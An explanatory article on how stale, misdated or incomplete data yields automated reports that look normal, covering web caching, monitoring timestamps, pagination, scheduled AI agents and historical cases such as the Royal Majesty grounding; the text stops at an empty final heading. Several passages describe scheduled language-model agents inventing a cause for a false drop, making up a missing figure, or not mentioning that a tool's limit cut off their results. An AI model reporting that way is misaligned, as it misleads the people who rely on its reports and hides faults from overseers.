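# Silent failure in automated reporting: how stale or incomplete data produces wrong reports that look normal

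## What a silent failure in an automated report is

An automated report is a document that software compiles and sends on a schedule, such as a morning sales summary, a weekly count of hospital admissions, or a nightly update on a computer system's status. A silent failure is a run that appears to succeed but produces a wrong or incomplete report, with no sign of the fault. The report arrives on time and in its usual layout, so readers have no particular reason to doubt it.

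Fixed programs write many of these reports, and scheduled agents now write others. A scheduled agent is a language model that runs at set times without a person present and uses tools to fetch data, run commands and write files. Programs and agents follow much the same steps.

### The reporting loop

Suppose a water company has three reservoirs, North, East and West, and its managers want a note each morning on how much water the reservoirs hold.

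At 07:00 on 7 October a scheduler, a program that starts other programs at set times, starts the run. Cron does this on Unix computers, and newer agent products have their own schedulers. One of these products is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works through messaging apps. OpenClaw's *Automations* describes a scheduler that stores jobs, wakes the agent at the right time and delivers the output to a chat channel, to another program's web address, or nowhere. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the scheduler runs inside a process called the Gateway, and no job starts unless the Gateway is running.

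The run then makes an API call. An API (application programming interface) is a fixed way for one program to request data from another, in this case from the database that collects the sensor readings. The answer comes back as structured text, often in a format called JSON, which pairs names with values:

```json
{
  "status": 200,
  "data": [
    {"reservoir": "North", "megalitres": 410, "measured_at": "2026-10-07T06:00"},
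    {"reservoir": "East",  "megalitres": 275, "measured_at": "2026-10-02T06:00"}
  ]
}
```

Each name and its value form a field, such as `megalitres` or `measured_at`. The `status` line is the response envelope, which shows whether the call succeeded. The number 200 is the web's standard code for success, and many APIs send it before the JSON instead of inside it. Everything under `data` is the payload, the data itself.

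Next the program parses the response, picking the fields it needs out of the text. It adds 410 and 275 to get 685, writes that number into the usual sentence, and delivers the note to the managers' chat channel. A few minutes later, a manager reads that the reservoirs hold 685 megalitres and carries on with other work.

The note is wrong because the East reading is five days old and West is missing. The envelope still has a 200 status because the database responded to the call. Nothing in the loop compares the dates with today's or counts the reservoirs.

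### The basic terms

A bathroom scale fails silently when it reads four kilos light and loudly when it shows "Err". In a reporting system, a loud failure is a run that stops, or reports an error that someone or something downstream can detect.

When the envelope carries an error code, the failure is signalled, and a programmer can easily make the run stop there. The faults in the reservoir response are unsignalled because the response is marked as a success.

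A stale value was true when the source recorded it but is no longer true when the report gives it, like the closing time on a café door that nobody changed after the summer. The as-of time is the latest moment at which a value is known to have been true at its source. Banks print it when they give a balance "as at close of business on Friday". It can be much earlier than the date on the report. The note of 7 October, for example, contains an East figure with an as-of time of 2 October. That figure may still be correct, since East may have stayed at 275 all week. But if East can gain or lose up to 10 megalitres a day, a reading five days old supports only the claim that East is within 50 megalitres of 275.

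Data is incomplete when the response lacks records or fields the report needs. Someone who works out a month's spending from a bank statement with the second page missing gets a total that is added correctly but is too low. How visible the gap is depends on the calculation. Suppose the West reservoir holds 340 megalitres. Leaving it out cuts the total from 1,025 to 685, and a manager who remembers yesterday's figure may well ask why. If the note gave the average per reservoir instead, the figure would move only from 341.7 to 342.5, which is too small a change to prompt a question.

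### Running, finishing and being right

An automated report job can fail in three ways. It may not run, because the machine was off. It may start but not finish, because it crashed or went past its time limit. Or it may finish and send a false report.

A process can also fail when the report itself is good. If it stops while sending the report, the report may or may not have gone out. In that case, OpenClaw marks the delivery of an interrupted one-off job "Unknown" and advises the operator to ask the recipient before trying again.

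Schedulers keep good records of whether a report ran and whether it was delivered. OpenClaw's run history separately records whether an automation ran, whether its result reached its destination and whether the whole request completed. It does not record whether the report is correct, and could hardly do so, since the scheduler has no second source to compare the report with. OpenClaw's *Automation troubleshooting* also warns that a run can end with the status `ok` after a command inside it failed, provided that the agent went on to write a reply. An operator who opens the run history can find a warning about the failed command in the diagnostics, but a reader who sees only the chat message cannot.

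OpenClaw's developers have closed some of this gap. The scheduler does not count a run as successful if the system blocked one of its commands. If an agent replies with only an interim remark such as "on it", the scheduler prompts it once more for the actual result. These guards only check whether the work took place, so a run that adds up only two of the three reservoirs still passes all of them.

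The problem also occurs in automation that doesn't use AI. Atlassian's *General troubleshooting guide for Jira automation*, which covers ordinary if-this-then-that rules in a work-tracking product, has an entry for a rule that completed with the status SUCCESS but did not produce the expected outcome.

### A script and an agent

A fixed script, a program whose steps a person wrote in advance, prints whatever value is in the field. For East, it prints 275 every day until somebody repairs the sensor. If the field disappeared, the script might crash, which would be obvious, or leave a blank that a reader could notice.

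A scheduler needs very little information about such a script. According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, OpenClaw passes on the text the script printed and records the run as `ok` if the script ended with exit code 0, the number a program returns when it finishes normally. Any other code, or a timeout, counts as an error and can trigger an alert.

The same scheduler can instead start an agent, in which a language model follows a plain-language instruction. The model chooses what to fetch, interprets the response and writes prose about it. Given the reservoir response, an agent might report that storage "has fallen by a third after a dry week", inventing a cause for a fall that never happened. It might instead flag the date on the East reading, which the script would do only if its author had included that test.

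Agents also vary from one run to the next, even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting meant to remove deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Good to Go*). One run may skip a file it should have read, and another may get a date format wrong. If each run is independently right with probability *p*, the probability that *K* runs are all right is *p* to the power *K*. For a daily report with *p* = 0.99, the chance of a 30-day month without a mistake is about 74%.

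Wang and colleagues propose using the model only once. Their example task, logging the weather in Beijing, has three steps: get the time, call a weather program, and add the result to a file. Their software records the steps of the first run, puts placeholders where the time and the results go, and from then on replays the steps without the model. In 100 replays the sequence of steps never changed. They conclude that once the recording is good, every later run succeeds unless the infrastructure breaks, so the chance of a month without failures is *p* itself.

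That follows only if success means taking the same steps. Wang and colleagues list the lack of output validation among their system's limitations, and their experiments measured token use, speed, consistency of steps and behaviour after faults, but not whether the logged weather was correct. If the weather service began returning last Tuesday's reading, the replay would still log it every half hour, because the recording has in effect turned the agent back into a script.

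### The unattended digest

Scheduled agents come in more than one form. An unattended digest produces a document on every run, for instance a summary of the day's changes to a software project. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, work through such a case. The scheduler creates a folder named after the date and starts the agent there with a restricted set of tools and a cap on the number of rounds it may take. Nobody is present to answer questions or approve actions, so the instruction fixes in advance what a finished run must look like. The agent has to write a file called `digest.md` and end its last message with exactly one line of this form, where N is the number of items in the digest:

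```
RESULT: {"path": "digest.md", "items": N}
```

A small program called the runner looks for that line. If the line is there, the runner gives the scheduler a record with the status "ok", the date, the file name and the count. If the line is missing, or the agent ran into a forbidden operation or used up its rounds, the run ends with an explicit error, and the scheduler can try again or alert an operator.

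The required line is a simple way to catch an agent that stopped halfway and ended with a polite closing message, but it does not check the content. An agent that summarised the reservoirs would end with `"items": 2`, which is a valid line, and only an operator who expected 3 could tell that something was wrong. Jin and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and report no quantitative evaluation, so nobody knows yet what share of faults the line would catch in use.

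OpenClaw's unattended jobs rely on a written instruction that the agent's final reply must be the finished product, not a plan or a question, and that the agent must state failures plainly. This helps with failures the agent has recognised.

### The check that sends nothing when all is well

A periodic check runs far more often and is mostly quiet. OpenClaw called its version the heartbeat. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, as it stood in July 2026, the agent received a standing instruction every 30 minutes by default to read a short checklist and reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention. OpenClaw removed that token from the start or end of the reply and discarded any remaining text of 300 characters or fewer. Other products work similarly. The example in Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* instructs an agent called Hermes to check a deployment every ten minutes and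 report meaningful changes.

There is a good reason for the quiet. A check every half hour would otherwise send 48 messages a day, nearly all of them to report that nothing has happened, and people check less once a system has proved reliable (psychologists call this automation complacency). The trouble is that an owner who hears nothing could be in any of these situations:

- Nothing needs attention.
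- The check did not run. The Gateway may have been down. OpenClaw also skipped heartbeats outside the owner's active hours, when other work was in the queue, when the checklist was empty and when no task was due. An owner who set the active hours to start and end at the same time got no heartbeats at all.
- The check ran and found something, but no message went out. The default delivery target was "none", so an owner who never changed it received nothing in any case. A short warning that the agent had mistakenly closed with HEARTBEAT_OK would also have gone in the bin.
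- The check ran on stale or incomplete data, and the agent concluded that all was well.

If the Gateway is down, no message arrives whether or not anything is wrong, so the operator can't learn anything from the silence. For an operator who suspects a problem, OpenClaw's *channel delivery and tools* points to the run history, with its statuses `ok`, `skipped` and `error`, and to the reasons for skipped heartbeats. Nous Research's *cron troubleshooting* lists a delivery fault, an empty output and a deliberate quiet marker as explanations for a job that runs but delivers nothing. These records can reveal skipped runs, errors and delivery faults, but they can't reveal that an agent was misled by old data, because it gives the same all-clear as an agent with good data. They also help only if someone is suspicious enough to check them.

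By November 2026, OpenClaw had turned heartbeats into ordinary automation jobs. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the default job, which still runs every 30 minutes, delivers to the owner's direct messages, and a missing delivery route no longer cancels a run before it starts. These changes address part of the third situation. But the agent now replies NO_REPLY when it has nothing to show, so the owner still receives no message when all is well.

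An automated job that skips its work need not do so silently. GitHub (2026) describes a scheduled agent that normally scans the structure of a codebase. One day it found no changes to relevant source files in the past 24 hours, so it skipped the scan and recorded a message giving that reason. Because the message includes what the agent checked and over what period, a programmer who changed a file that morning can see that it is wrong. OpenClaw's developers reason similarly about jobs that stay disabled while waiting for a confirmation that never comes. They call this a "silent non-outcome" and consider it worse than a job that runs and produces a visible error.

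### What kinds of evidence there are

Silent failures are hard to count because the ones nobody finds are never recorded. Analyzing systems from documentation like that above can show that a failure is possible and how it would happen, but not how often it does. Case reports show that failures have happened and what the consequences were, but only for failures that somebody eventually noticed. Production records add numbers from systems in daily use, but these are also biased towards failures that the logs or staff picked up.

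Experiments make silent failures easier to count. Researchers who deliberately give an agent faulty data know the right answer in advance, so they can count every error it misses, though the tasks are artificial. Experiments on people count the errors human readers miss in the same way, usually in sessions much shorter than the months over which a manager gets used to a morning report. Records of real review work cover those longer periods and show what people do when checking is their job, but how many errors there were to find is rarely known.

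## How a stale or incomplete field becomes a normal-looking report

Suppose a program adds up the stock in a company's five warehouses each morning. A careful programmer has it run two checks on the data first. A type check confirms that each value is the right kind, such as a number for a stock count. A schema check confirms that the data has the expected fields in the expected places.

Both checks test the form of the data. A stock figure of 2,000 units passes them on the day somebody counts the stock and still passes a month later, when the shelves are empty. If the response covers four warehouses instead of five, all four records pass too, unless the programmer wrote a rule requiring five. Data can become stale or go missing at several points between the warehouse and the report, and at most of them the response still arrives with status 200.

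### Old copies from a cache

A cache stores earlier responses and sits between a program and the origin server, which holds the original data. When the program requests something the cache already has, the cache can return its copy without contacting the origin. This makes the web much faster. A report job's requests may pass through several caches its author doesn't know about.

*HTTP Caching*, by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, defines a web cache's copy as "fresh" while its age is below its freshness lifetime. The origin server usually sets this lifetime with an instruction such as `max-age=600`, meaning 600 seconds. If the server allows a day and the stock changes after an hour, the copy still counts as fresh for another 23 hours, although its value is no longer true.

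Some servers set no limit on how long a cache can reuse their data. The cache may then estimate a limit from the time since the data last changed, typically 10% of that time. A stock record that last changed 50 days ago could therefore count as fresh for five days. This estimate is reasonable for a page of opening hours, but not for the stock record of a warehouse that stood idle for seven weeks and started shipping this morning.

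When a cached copy's time limit has passed, the cache normally checks with the origin before using the copy again. If the origin replies with a server error, the cache can pass the error on. Where the rules allow old copies, it can instead act as if the origin had not responded and send the old copy without signalling the failure.

*HTTP Cache-Control Extensions for Stale Content* (Nottingham, 2010) gives an example. A server sends the word "success" with a lifetime of 600 seconds and an instruction, `stale-if-error=1200`, that lets a cache reuse its copy for another 1,200 seconds if an error occurs. After 900 seconds, the cache checks with the server and gets a 500 error. It may then send the requesting program the old "success" with the status 200 and one extra line, `Age: 900`.

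The cache doesn't have to pass the error on until the copy is more than 1,800 seconds old. Before then, the only sign of trouble is the `Age` header, which a program misses if it reads only the status and the payload.

Under Nottingham's rules, an old copy should also have carried a `Warning` header. Fielding and colleagues later withdrew that header because caches did not add it in practice, and they recommend looking at `Age` instead. An `Age` header shows that the response came from a cache, but a response without one may also have come from a cache.

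A related instruction, `stale-while-revalidate`, lets a cache send an old copy at once and fetch a new one in the background. This does little harm on a busy website, where one visitor gets a slightly old page and the next gets the new one. It can do much more harm to a daily report. Suppose the server sets a lifetime of 600 seconds and allows a further 86,400 seconds (one day) of stale use, and the 07:00 report is the only program that uses the cache. Each morning the stored copy is 24 hours old, which is within the limit of 24 hours and 10 minutes. The report gets yesterday's stock, and its request prompts the cache to fetch today's stock, which will go into tomorrow's report. Every report is therefore a day behind, although every response has the status 200.

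Nottingham's document permits this behaviour but does not require it, so what happens depends on the software. Arutyunyan (2016) records in *Cache* that nginx, a widely used web server, added both instructions. Before the change, nginx used stale copies only if whoever ran it turned this on in the settings. Since then, a header from the server behind nginx can also turn it on, so the people running the cache may not know it is happening.

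A good argument for serving old copies is that most people would rather read a page from 15 minutes ago than an error message. The standard also lets a server mark a response `must-revalidate`, which requires a cache to return an error if it cannot check an expired copy. Fielding and colleagues reserve this for data where a failed check could cause incorrect operation, and a stock report might well qualify. Only the server can impose this requirement. A report program can request a fresh copy, but caches may ignore the request.

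The standard also doesn't govern what a program does with data after fetching it, and businesses often store further copies at that stage, such as saved query results and tables of totals computed overnight. Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) studied such copies in *ChurnBench*, using a simulated company whose staff, software licences and prices kept changing. An agent answered 180 questions from stored data, and the researchers counted the answers that had been true when the system last refreshed the data but were no longer true when the agent gave them.

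Twenty-eight days after the store was built, its copies led to 4 errors if the system refreshed each kind of record on a schedule, and 45 if it never refreshed them. One day after the store was built, there were 7 either way. While the refreshes ran, errors depended on the time between refreshes multiplied by how often the record changes, and little on the age of the store as a whole. Contract terms were 29 days old and caused none of the errors at 28 days, because contracts rarely change. Prices, which the system refreshed weekly, caused all 4 errors that remained.

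The data were synthetic and a single model answered every question, so the counts are weak evidence of how common stale answers are in real companies. The rule about refresh times and rates of change should still apply there, because it is mostly arithmetic. If a price changes at random about once every 70 days, a copy that is five days old has roughly a 7% chance of being out of date.

### Old values with new dates

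A stale value would be fairly easy to spot if it always kept its original date. Often it doesn't.

Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system, normally collects numbers directly from each program at short intervals. A job that runs for ten seconds a night is rarely running when Prometheus collects, so it can send its numbers to the Pushgateway, which stores them for Prometheus to collect later. Prometheus' *When to use the Pushgateway* says that the Pushgateway keeps supplying those numbers forever unless somebody deletes them, even if the machine that sent them no longer exists. When Prometheus collects directly from a program, the numbers disappear along with the program, and an automatic signal shows whether the program responded. Numbers sent through the Pushgateway have neither safeguard.

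The date changes too, because Prometheus keeps one timestamp for each reading, and for numbers from the Pushgateway that is the time of collection. According to a copy of the manual on GitHub, this is because Prometheus treats a number as gone if it gets no reading for five minutes. A nightly figure with its true time attached would therefore disappear five minutes after the job left it.

Suppose a nightly job recorded a stock figure of 2,000 on 2 October and then stopped running. On the morning of 7 October, Prometheus returns 2,000 with a timestamp from the past minute or so. The response has a success status, the value is a number, and the timestamp is a valid date. Even a rule that rejects anything more than a day old would accept it.

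According to a later copy of the manual on Ecosyste.ms, the Pushgateway also publishes the time of each job's last successful delivery as a separate number, `push_time_seconds`. A report author who checked it would see 2 October and could notice the problem. But this number only shows when the job ran. If the job runs every night and reads a file that stopped changing last week, it delivers 2,000 again with a new delivery time. No system after the file has a record of the as-of time, which is when the last real count was made.

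Ordinary databases have the same problem. Many tables have a column such as `updated_at` that changes whenever a program rewrites the row, even if the stock figure in it is old.

### Records that never arrive

Many APIs return long lists one page at a time, with a marker that shows where the next page starts. A program that ignores the marker receives only the first page, with a status of 200. HTTP's code for partial content, 206, doesn't apply because it covers fragments of a single response, and the first page is a complete response to its request. Each record on the page is also complete, so the type and schema checks pass.

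A program that reads only the first page of an API's results may work properly for years. Suppose the API returns 100 records a page and the company stocks 96 product lines. The report is right until the company adds a fifth new line, and from then on it leaves out at least one, although nobody has changed the program. If the API lists the oldest products first, the newest ones never appear, and managers probably want to know about those most.

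*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports gaps of this sort in scientific databases that AI agents use. An agent often reaches a database through a wrapper, a small program that translates between the agent and the database's API. In a search of the Electron Microscopy Data Bank, which has more than 61,000 entries, the agent could get at most 1,000 rows. In a European register of clinical trials, results came in pages, and the agent misjudged whether it had them all as a result.

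The researchers confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases across 15 databases. They traced 52 to the API and 25 to the wrapper, so in most cases the information was lost before it reached the model. They built the test cases around faults they already suspected, so 91 out of 198 is not an estimate of how often such failures occur.

Truncation, the cutting off of a response at a size limit, may or may not cause an error, depending on where the cut falls. JSON that stops in the middle of a record lacks its closing brackets, so the program cannot parse it and reports an error. A plain table that stops at the end of a row is still a valid table, so the missing rows cause no error. When an agent is involved, the software around the language model may also shorten a long response, because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In the same audit of scientific databases,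 the agent generally reported obvious problems, such as a refused login, but often failed to mention that a wrapper's limit might have shortened its results.

### Renamed fields and empty values

A program can also receive all the records and still lose a number. This line of Python adds up the stock:

```python
total = sum(row.get("units") or 0 for row in data)
```

The line of code adds up the value of `units` for each warehouse, using 0 if there isn't one. Programmers write `or 0` so that one blank value doesn't crash the whole report. Suppose one warehouse installs new software that changes the field's name from `units` to `units_on_hand`. The line finds no `units`, adds 0, and gives a total of 8,000 instead of 10,000. The same thing happens if the field keeps its name but contains null, which is how JSON marks a missing value.

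The server returns a 200 status because it did what the program requested. A type check on the total passes because 8,000 is a number. A schema check may also pass, depending on how strict it is. In JSON Schema, a common language for writing such checks, fields are optional unless the author lists them as required, and fields the schema doesn't name are allowed by default. A stricter schema would catch the new name, but it would catch the null only if the author had ruled nulls out, which isn't possible for a field that some records properly leave empty.

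Once the program has turned a null into a zero, no later step can distinguish an empty warehouse from one whose stock is unknown. Databases commonly skip nulls when they calculate an average, but the gap is then hard to notice, as with the missing reservoir.

The audit of scientific databases contains real examples. BiGG Models, a collection of models of cell metabolism, returned null for one model's organism, although its website showed the organism elsewhere. For some studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, the agent received a success status and an empty list of outcomes, while a person using the website would have seen a notice that no results had been posted. The wrapper for a database of bacterial and viral genomes dropped the fields describing each genome's quality that the API had supplied.

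An agent might handle a renamed field better than a script, because if it finds `units_on_hand` where `units` used to be, it may well work out that they mean the same thing. It has much less information to work with when a value is missing, and it may treat the gap as a zero, leave it out, or make up a figure.

### One frozen feed among five

The five warehouses hold 2,000 units each, 10,000 in all. On day 0 the data feed from one of them freezes. The program keeps receiving 2,000 for that warehouse, although its stock falls by 60 units a day. Suppose for now that stock at the other four stays level.

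| Day | Reported total | True total | Total too high by | True stock at the frozen warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0% | 2,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 9,940 | 0.6% | 1,940 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9,700 | 3.1% | 1,700 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 9,400 | 6.4% | 1,400 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 8,800 | 13.6% | 800 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 8,200 | 22.0% | 200 |

After *d* days, the report overstates total stock by 60*d*/(10,000 − 60*d*), where the denominator is the true total. On day 10, it overstates stock at the warehouse with the frozen figure by 43%, but total stock by only 6.4%, because the other four figures are correct.

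In practice, the other four's stock goes up and down with sales and deliveries, which hides the missing decline. If their combined stock typically changes by 200 units from one day to the next, the reported total might run 10,000, 9,830, 10,050, 9,910, which looks normal. The 60 units a day that should be subtracted are less than a third of that typical change. If the other four stayed level, the report would show exactly 10,000 every morning, and somebody would eventually ask why.

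An alarm that goes off when the total moves by more than 5% overnight makes matters worse. It never goes off during the freeze, because a frozen total doesn't move. If an engineer repairs the feed just before the report on day 10, the total falls overnight from about 10,000 to about 9,400, and the alarm goes off at the first correct report since the freeze.

Missing data is easier to detect at first. If a warehouse drops out of the response altogether, the total falls by 2,000 overnight and triggers the alarm. But if nobody investigates that day, the next report is compared with the reduced total of 8,000 and looks normal.

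### Why the fault continues

Running a report again will probably correct an agent's random slip, but it won't correct an error caused by a frozen feed. The same code reads the same feed every morning and gets the same wrong number, even if the agent describes the stock in new words each day.

Comparing today's report with yesterday's doesn't help much either. The total is 600 units too high on day 10 and was 540 too high on day 9, so the change between them is off by only 60. An agent that receives earlier reports as background has a similar problem, because more than a week of those reports are consistent with the frozen figure.

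Companies often monitor their reports with a separate program, but that program may read the same bad source. If it recalculates the total from the database that holds the frozen figure, it gets the same answer and records a match, which confirms only that the report program added the numbers correctly.

A monitor can also fail to measure what its name suggests. ChurnBench had a counter for stored records that had passed their time limit. The counter read zero with scheduled refreshes on, because every record was renewed in time, and also with them off, because the system then skipped the time-limit check. An operator who watched only this counter would have seen no difference between the setting with 4 stale answers and the one with 45.

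### Gray failure

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Much of the engineering that keeps large computer systems running assumes that a component either works or stops. In the researchers' experience, most cloud incidents involve gray failure, their term for when a component only partly works, such as a network switch that loses some of the data passing through it.

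In one case, a software fault disconnected some virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out, from the network, so customers' programs on them could not do their work. The monitoring system relied on heartbeats, regular signals that a machine is alive. A helper program on the same physical computer collected these signals through a local connection and forwarded them, bypassing the broken network. The monitor therefore kept recording the machines as healthy, and nobody repaired them until a customer complained.

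Huang and colleagues define gray failure by this difference between what a monitor detects and what a user experiences, which they call differential observability. In their model, an observer gathers information on the system's health, a reactor starts repairs when the observer detects a problem, and applications or people use the system. A gray failure occurs when at least one user experiences a problem but the observer detects none.

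| | Users notice no problem | A user notices a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer detects no problem** | No failure | Gray failure |
| **Observer detects a problem** | Early warning or false alarm | Open failure, such as a crash |

An open failure soon gets fixed because the reactor starts work on it. During a gray failure the reactor does nothing, because it depends on the observer, which has not detected the problem. Li and Huang (2024) gave the same explanation in *Gray Failure*, with case studies from Azure, seven years after the original paper.

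For the stock report, the observer is the scheduler's run history, which lists a successful run every morning. The model doesn't fit perfectly, because gray failure requires a user who notices something, as people do when a network is slow or broken. The manager who reads "10,000 units" notices nothing, since a wrong number can be as easy to read as a right one. In the table, the first weeks of the frozen feed would therefore count as no failure, although every report is wrong.

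The frozen feed becomes a gray failure when someone compares the report with the actual stock. For example, a warehouse worker might go to collect 300 units and find 200. Otherwise, the warehouse runs out on day 34, while the report still lists 2,000 units there. Even then, the worker has to tell someone who can connect the empty shelf with the stock figure in the report, and many would assume that the last delivery was short.

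### What share of reports is wrong

The cost of a slow discovery can be put as a formula. Let *U* be the mean number of good runs before a fault occurs, and *D* the mean number of runs from the first wrong report until someone finds the fault and fixes it. Over a long period with *n* faults there are about *nU* good reports and *nD* wrong ones. The share of wrong reports is therefore *nD*/(*nU* + *nD*), which simplifies to:

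**share of wrong reports = *D*/(*U* + *D*)**

If a fault occurs after every 200 good runs on average and takes 14 runs to find, 14 of every 214 reports are wrong, or 6.5%. If someone found each fault after a single wrong report, the share would be 1/201, or 0.5%. Faults are equally common in both cases, so the thirteenfold difference comes entirely from how long they take to notice.

The share depends only on the ratio of *D* to *U*, so finding faults twice as fast would lower it from 6.5% to 3.4%, as would making them half as common.

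The formula is for a report with one source of faults. If a report has ten feeds, each with the same *U* and *D* and each failing independently, it is completely right only when all ten are working. The chance of that is (200/214)^10, or 51%, so about half of the reports would contain at least one wrong figure.

*D* is also hard to estimate because it is a mean, so a single long-lived fault can dominate it. Suppose a team finds nine faults after 7 runs each and a tenth after 365 runs. The mean is 42.8 runs, which implies that 17.6% of reports are wrong. Using the typical duration of 7 runs instead would give only 3.4%. The team's records also omit faults that nobody has found yet, so an estimate of *D* from those records will usually be too low.

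## Documented cases from shipping, news, public health and climate data

Investigators, newspapers and public agencies have described in great detail six silent failures that happened between 1995 and 2020. In each, an automated system passed on old, estimated, misdated or incomplete data in its usual format. None of the six involved a language model.

### A ship's position that was only an estimate

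The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. At 22:25 the next evening, with 1,509 people on board, it ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Its officers thought they were in a shipping lane 17 miles away. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board held hearings and tested the equipment, and its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the position error to a loose cable.

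The ship's GPS receiver calculated the ship's position from satellite signals until the cable came away from its antenna, about an hour after departure. It then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known position and the ship's speed and compass heading. This estimate didn't account for the wind and current, which pushed the ship west of its route by about half a mile an hour on average.

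The receiver did signal the change by marking the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid. But STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read that mark. The company expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send empty fields, send nothing, or repeat the same position, all of which the autopilot could detect. Instead, the autopilot kept receiving new positions that moved steadily towards Boston. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had assumed that any device using its data would read the mark.

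The autopilot also had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate were more than 200 metres apart. Once the GPS receiver was using dead reckoning too, both positions came from the same compass and speed readings. They therefore agreed almost exactly, and the alarm did not sound while both drifted miles from the ship's true position. The officers relied on this alarm because it had usually sounded during earlier GPS faults.

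The receiver's own warnings were easy to miss. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch, and then showed the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It could also trigger a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with the electronic map.

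A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position when the ship ran aground, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems' positions at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found them about a mile apart. By then they must have been well over ten miles apart, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them.

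The officers had further chances to notice the error. The chief officer was expecting a buoy at the entrance to the Boston lanes, and an object appeared on the radar at about the right time and place. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles away. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but he told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He took no action when lookouts reported unexpected red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead. The depth alarm might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbours.

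An automatic logger on the bridge took its course and speed from the GPS receiver, and its records contained evidence of the fault. From 13:11 on the first day, it recorded courses alternating between 197° and 0° while the ship was steering about 336°. The logged speed was 12.7 knots at every reading. Nobody seems to have looked at the log until after the accident.

The NTSB says the failure went undetected for more than 34 hours, counting the whole voyage. Measured from the final loss of satellite data, the period was about 33 hours. The NTSB thought the officers may have stopped using a second source because GPS had worked well for them for three and a half years. It recommended that navigation systems compare independent receivers and that critical alarms continue until someone turns them off. STN Atlas later updated its software to a newer data standard and took steps to keep receivers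 that use dead reckoning off its systems.

### Old news with a new date

On 10 December 2002, the Chicago Tribune reported that United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. The article remained for years in the online archive of the South Florida Sun-Sentinel, which had the same owner. At one in the morning on Sunday 7 September 2008, a link to it appeared in the Sun-Sentinel's list of popular business stories. *Tribune Findings on United Airlines Story From December 2002*, the owner's press release as reposted on a pilots' forum (BoredwLife, 2008), attributes this to the number of visits to the article, which may have been small at that hour.

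Google News finds articles with a crawler, a program that visits websites and follows new links. According to Google's own account, *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008), the crawler had visited the list 19 minutes earlier, so it treated the link as new and followed it. The Sun-Sentinel later admitted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Everything Old Is New Again* (2008) that the article had lost its 2002 date. The page showed the date 7 September 2008, and Google News indexed the article as a new story.

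About 33 hours later, a reporter at Income Securities Advisors, a small publisher of financial information, searched Google for "bankruptcy 2008" and found the article, the firm's president told the Honolulu Advertiser. The false date may have helped the article appear in a search for current bankruptcies. At 10:53 on Monday morning, the firm sent out the news on Bloomberg terminals, which many traders use.

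United's shares fell from $12.30 on Friday to as low as $3, according to the Los Angeles Times' *United’s shares plunge 76% on bogus bankruptcy report* (2008), before Nasdaq halted trading at about 11:07. The Columbia Journalism Review put the temporary loss to shareholders at more than a billion dollars. United denied the story, and the shares recovered most of their value that day. Nasdaq let the trades stand, so investors who had sold near the bottom kept their losses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*.

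The two companies blamed each other. Google pointed to the date on the page. In a statement quoted by Out-Law News, the Sun-Sentinel's owner replied that the text was clearly about events in 2002 and that the readers' comments below it were dated that year. Both were right, since a person who read the whole article could have worked out that it was from 2002, but the crawler used the page's date and traders acted on a headline. Google removed the article once it learned of the mistake.

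A wrong date also caused a false earthquake report in 2017. The US Geological Survey (USGS) sends automatic earthquake alerts to subscribers, and the Los Angeles Times program Quakebot turns them into short news stories. That June, researchers at the California Institute of Technology corrected the location of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake that had struck Santa Barbara in 1925. A seismologist had noticed the error, according to Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017). The USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes* explains that the alert software misread the year of the corrected record as 2025 and sent out the old earthquake as a new one.

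Quakebot wrote its story from the alert, and the Los Angeles Times published it and soon retracted it. The newspaper explained in a tweet, quoted in CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*, that Quakebot relies on USGS alerts and that this one was incorrect. The alert looked official except for its date, which was eight years in the future. According to the BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded*, few other news organisations reacted directly, because they noticed the date. A Los Angeles Times spokesperson told iMediaEthics, for *No LA Earthquake* (2017), that an editor reviews every Quakebot post before publication, so an editor probably had the chance to stop this one.

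The USGS planned to change its alert software to prevent a repeat. Its list of errata also describes corrections that failed silently. In May 2015, distant earthquakes off Alaska and Japan set off false alerts for California. Seismologists deleted the false events quickly, but a software fault stopped the deletion notices from reaching subscribers.

In August 2011, an analyst accidentally deleted the record of a real magnitude 3.5 earthquake near San Leandro, and the system told subscribers to disregard the earthquake. Staff restored the record on the website about 40 minutes later. The system did not tell subscribers about the correction, because it sends an update only when the magnitude changes significantly.

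### September's temperatures in October

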